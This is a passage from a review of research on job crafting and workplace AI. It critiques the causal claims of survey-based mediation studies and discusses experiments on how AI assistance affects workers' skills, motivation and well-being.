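0.15 × 0.36 ≈ 0.05.

Holman and colleagues conclude that when workers craft their job demands, those demands increase strain. However, people who sought challenges were less strained overall (a correlation of −0.15), because the direct link between seeking challenges and lower strain outweighed the indirect link through demands. The indirect link also disappeared in a model that included several kinds of crafting at once.

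People who tried to reduce hindering demands had slightly more of them, and slightly more strain. Their efforts may have failed, but it is at least as likely that people with many hindering demands have the most reason to try to reduce them. Holman and colleagues used measurements from a single point in time, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

Demerouti (2026), in *Job Crafting Revisited: Current Insights, Emerging Challenges, and Future Directions*, also covers both benefits and harms. She recommends balanced crafting because too much can increase workload and lead to burnout. This is consistent with what Ranganathan and Ye saw at a company where generative AI intensified people's work.

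### Does crafting connect AI to better outcomes?

Several recent surveys treat job crafting as a mediator between AI and outcomes such as satisfaction. In these models, AI encourages people to craft their jobs, which then makes them better off.

*Perceived AI support and work outcomes* (Willemsen, Hopp and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2024 survey of 695 office and knowledge workers in Germany who used AI at work. Forty-one percent had started using their AI system on their own initiative. The most common systems were for data analysis (33%), followed by generative AI (27%) and conversational AI (14%), so the results are only partly about tools like ChatGPT.

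Respondents rated how much the AI system supported them, for example by relieving them of tasks they disliked. They also answered the 21 questions in Tims and colleagues' job crafting scale. People who felt more supported did more approach crafting (a coefficient of 0.63) and more avoidance crafting, though this second link was weaker (0.30). The table shows how each outcome changed, in standard deviations, with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of crafting or in AI support.

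| Outcome | Approach crafting | Avoidance crafting | AI support, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.71 | −0.16 | 0.37 |
| Perceived productivity | 0.72 | −0.10 | 0.39 |
| Work engagement | 0.78 | No clear link | 0.47 |
| Thoughts of leaving | −0.17 | 0.42 | No clear link |
| Burnout | −0.24 | 0.20 | −0.12 |

AI support had no clear overall link with thoughts of leaving because its links through the two kinds of crafting offset each other. Support was associated with fewer such thoughts through approach crafting (−0.11) and more through avoidance crafting (0.12).

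Willemsen and colleagues had expected supported employees to do less avoidance crafting, because people with more resources usually do less of it. They suggest that some employees used AI to hand off exhausting tasks and moved on to better ones. In written comments, respondents described delegating text generation to AI, focusing on creative or challenging tasks and using the time saved to work with their team. Employees who work this way could agree with a questionnaire item such as "I make sure that my work is mentally less intense" just as readily as employees who are withdrawing from their work.

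The apparent harm from avoidance crafting also needs careful reading. Its simple correlation with job satisfaction was 0.007, or practically nothing. The negative link appears only when people who do the same amount of approach crafting are compared. A rough calculation from the simple correlations shows how this happens:

(0.007 − 0.492 × 0.356) / (1 − 0.356²) ≈ −0.19,

where 0.492 is the correlation between approach crafting and satisfaction, and 0.356 the correlation between the two kinds of crafting. People who avoided more also tended to seek more, and this hid the difference. The result gives little reason to worry about an accountant who automates her invoices in order to advise more clients. An accountant who only sheds work is a more worrying case. Thoughts of leaving are an exception, because their simple correlation with avoidance crafting was already 0.396.

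Little can be concluded about people who adopted AI on their own. Willemsen and colleagues report that they were less satisfied, felt less productive and thought more about leaving, perhaps because unhappy workers go looking for tools. But according to the method description, people whose organisation had introduced the AI were coded as 1, and the same coefficients would then mean that those people were the less satisfied group. Either the reported finding or the description of the coding must be wrong, and the published figures do not show which.

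Three smaller surveys from China also linked AI, job crafting and outcomes. *Employee–AI Collaboration and Career Sustainability* (Jiang, Zhang and Yan, 2026) surveyed employees who had to use AI at work. *How AI Awareness Impacts Employee Adaptive Performance* (Li and Sun, 2026) surveyed staff at ten manufacturers in Suzhou. *The innovation paradox in human-AI symbiosis* (Wang and Long, 2025) studied innovative behaviour, mainly with education and training in mind.

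| Survey | Participants and design | Outcome | Role of job crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Zhang and Yan | 398 employees, three waves, three weeks apart | Feeling that one's career can last and adapt | Accounts for 0.18 of a total link of 0.42 with AI collaboration |
| Li and Sun | 369 employees, three waves, a month apart | Adapting to changes at work | Indirect link of 0.163 for seeing AI as a challenge and −0.094 for seeing it as a hindrance |
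| Wang and Long | 250 employees, two waves, three months apart | Innovative behaviour | Strengthens the benefits of AI and weakens its harms |

In the survey by Jiang, Zhang and Yan, the indirect link through job crafting was stronger among people who clearly understood what the AI was for and who was responsible for what (0.16) than among those who did not (0.07). An employee who doesn't know whether she will take the blame for a chatbot's mistakes has good reason not to rearrange her work around the chatbot.

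Li and Sun's indirect links are probably somewhat too large. Their estimate for seeing AI as a challenge fell by 0.127, from 0.364 to 0.237, once they accounted for crafting. In an ordinary regression, that drop should equal the indirect link, but they report 0.163. They also lost almost half of the 687 people who answered the first questionnaire, and those who stayed may have been coping better.

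Wang and Long treated job crafting as something that changes the effects of AI adoption, not as a result of it. In their model, AI adoption makes employees feel obliged to improve things, which encourages innovation, but also makes them feel insecure, which discourages it. Employees who craft their tasks more get more of the benefit and less of the harm. An employer who believed this model would encourage crafting before introducing AI, whereas under the other models, supportive AI should encourage crafting by itself.

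### Why these surveys cannot show what causes what

A mediation analysis starts with an assumed order of events and estimates how strong each step would be if that order were correct. It doesn't test the order. The data of Willemsen and colleagues illustrate the problem. AI support and approach crafting had a simple correlation of 0.484, approach crafting and engagement 0.601, and AI support and engagement 0.396. If AI support leads to crafting and crafting leads to engagement, the indirect link is

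0.484 × 0.535 ≈ 0.26,

where 0.535 is the link between crafting and engagement among people who feel equally supported. Crafting would then account for about 65% of the connection between AI support and engagement.

The order could also be the reverse. Engaged people may do more crafting, and people who have arranged their jobs well may find AI more supportive. The same three correlations then give

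0.601 × 0.385 ≈ 0.23,

where 0.385 is the link between crafting and AI support among equally engaged people. Crafting now accounts for about 58% of the connection. Both orders look convincing, but an employer who bought a more supportive AI system to raise engagement would be disappointed if the second were true. Willemsen and colleagues themselves say that they cannot rule out reverse effects.

Crafting could appear to matter even if it had no effect. Suppose a company has 100 enthusiastic and 100 unenthusiastic employees. Each enthusiastic employee has an 80% chance of finding AI helpful, an 80% chance of crafting their job and an 80% chance of being engaged. For each unenthusiastic employee, each chance is 20%. Only enthusiasm affects these three outcomes.

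In this example, 80 of the 100 employees who find AI helpful are enthusiasts. On average, 64 of these enthusiasts and 4 of the other 20 employees craft their jobs, for a total of 68, compared with 32 of the 100 employees who do not find AI helpful. Similarly, an average of 68 of every 100 employees who craft their jobs are engaged, compared with 32 of every 100 who do not. A standard mediation analysis would attribute about a quarter of the link between helpful AI and engagement to crafting, even though training everyone to craft their jobs would not make anyone more engaged.

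Spacing the questions over several weeks does not remove this problem, because someone who is enthusiastic in the first week is probably still enthusiastic in the seventh. Jiang, Zhang and Yan, like Liu and colleagues, measured each variable only once, so they couldn't see whether anyone's prospects had improved. They acknowledge that people who craft their jobs may seek out AI.

The questionnaires also measure little about crafting a job around AI in particular. Both this survey and the German one included a question about whether people try to learn new things at work. Li and Sun asked whether people think about how their job gives their life purpose. Someone could score high on these questions without changing anything because of AI. These researchers mostly found that employees who think well of AI are also more proactive in general, and that proactive employees feel better about their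 work.

A trial could separate the effects of job crafting from those of the AI tool by giving everyone the same tool and teaching a random half to craft their jobs with it. Van Ingen's two-week course was a small step towards such a trial.

### What happens to people's skills?

Law and Varanasi describe practitioners who learned through generative AI and others who skipped learning because they were short of time. Researchers can study this difference more directly than well-being, because they can randomly assign some people to use AI and then have everyone take a test without it.

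In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete short programming tasks with a Python library they did not know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without help. The developers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

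The developers who had the assistant write all the code, or kept handing it their errors to fix, averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it produced, scored 65% or more, about as well as people without AI.

The gap between developers with and without AI is an effect of having AI. The differences within the AI group are closer to an effect of crafting, because these developers all had the same tool and chose how to work with it. But because they chose their own approach, those who learned more may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The subgroups were also tiny, some with two or three people.

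Outside the laboratory, people's confidence seems to influence how critically they think while using AI. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. They also described their effort shifting from gathering information to verifying it, and from carrying out tasks to steering them.

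The survey relies on people's own reports of their thinking and doesn't show that anyone's ability declined. Thinking less about a task can be sensible if the tool is reliable and little depends on the result. But the pattern is worrying for beginners, who have the least reason to be confident in their own judgement and may therefore check the least.

AI help can also affect how people feel about the next task. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants did a work task, such as writing a performance review, either with ChatGPT or alone, and then did a different task. ChatGPT improved performance on the first task, but people who then worked alone did no better on the second than those who had never had help. After switching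 from ChatGPT to working alone, people's intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the task for its own sake, fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%.

Participants also felt more in control when they worked alone again, so the change was not entirely unpleasant. The tasks were short, and participants chose neither the tasks nor which parts to give to the AI. Workers who craft their own jobs might keep the parts they enjoy, which could protect them from some of the loss.

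Other research suggests that people can learn from working with AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained most. When the system broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

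Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning not cheating* that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practised alone, but improved more on a later test without AI. Seeing a good AI-written example worked about as well as practising with the tool.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A support agent or an applicant can improve by imitating good examples, which AI supplies in abundance. A developer has to understand why code works to find an error in it, but she can copy a correct solution without understanding it. If so, people learn what good work looks like from AI better than they learn how to repair bad work. Newer AI agents may offer fewer chances to learn, because someone who receives a finished result has less reason to look at the steps.

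### Better off by which measure?

Suppose a junior developer has two days to connect her company's website to a payment service she has never used. She can have an AI agent write all the code, or write it herself and have the agent explain the service as she goes. The table gives a likely verdict on each choice, judging from the research above.

| Measure | The agent writes everything | The agent explains |
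|---|---|---|
| Output this week | Probably finished on time | May be late |
| Her skill in a year | She has learned little about the service | She can probably find faults in similar code |
| Her well-being | Less pressure now, perhaps less interest in coding alone | More pressure now, perhaps more pride |
| Her colleagues | A reviewer must check code that its author can't explain | A reviewer can ask her about it |
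| Her employer | A quick delivery, with a risk of slow repairs | A slower delivery and a more capable employee |

The conclusion about skill is the least certain, because Shen and Tamkin tested people immediately and none of the studies described here tested people a year later. It also depends on whether she will still need the skill. If agents become good enough to repair payment faults without her, she may lose nothing important by never learning how. People have stopped using many skills that earlier machines replaced, without regretting it.

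The argument is weaker for the skills people need to supervise AI. In the quiz, the developers with AI fell furthest behind on finding errors, which supervisors must do when an agent's code looks right but isn't. Some engineers at Anthropic worry about losing these skills, and junior developers may never acquire them.

A developer's deadline affects how she uses an AI agent as much as her preferences do. Even if she wants to learn, she may have the agent write everything if her manager counts only finished features. If learning takes longer, she has to use her own time unless her employer allows for it in the schedule. The employer also benefits from her learning, but only if she stays.

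Employees and employers can therefore judge the same crafting differently. In the questionnaire they used to measure career prospects, Jiang, Zhang and Yan asked people whether their career allows them to "rebrand or reposition" themselves. A worker who uses AI to build skills that other companies want would score well on it, but her employer might lose her. The German employees who did more avoidance crafting thought more often about leaving. That is a warning for an employer, but for someone in a bad job, doing less work while looking for a better job may be the most sensible form of crafting available.
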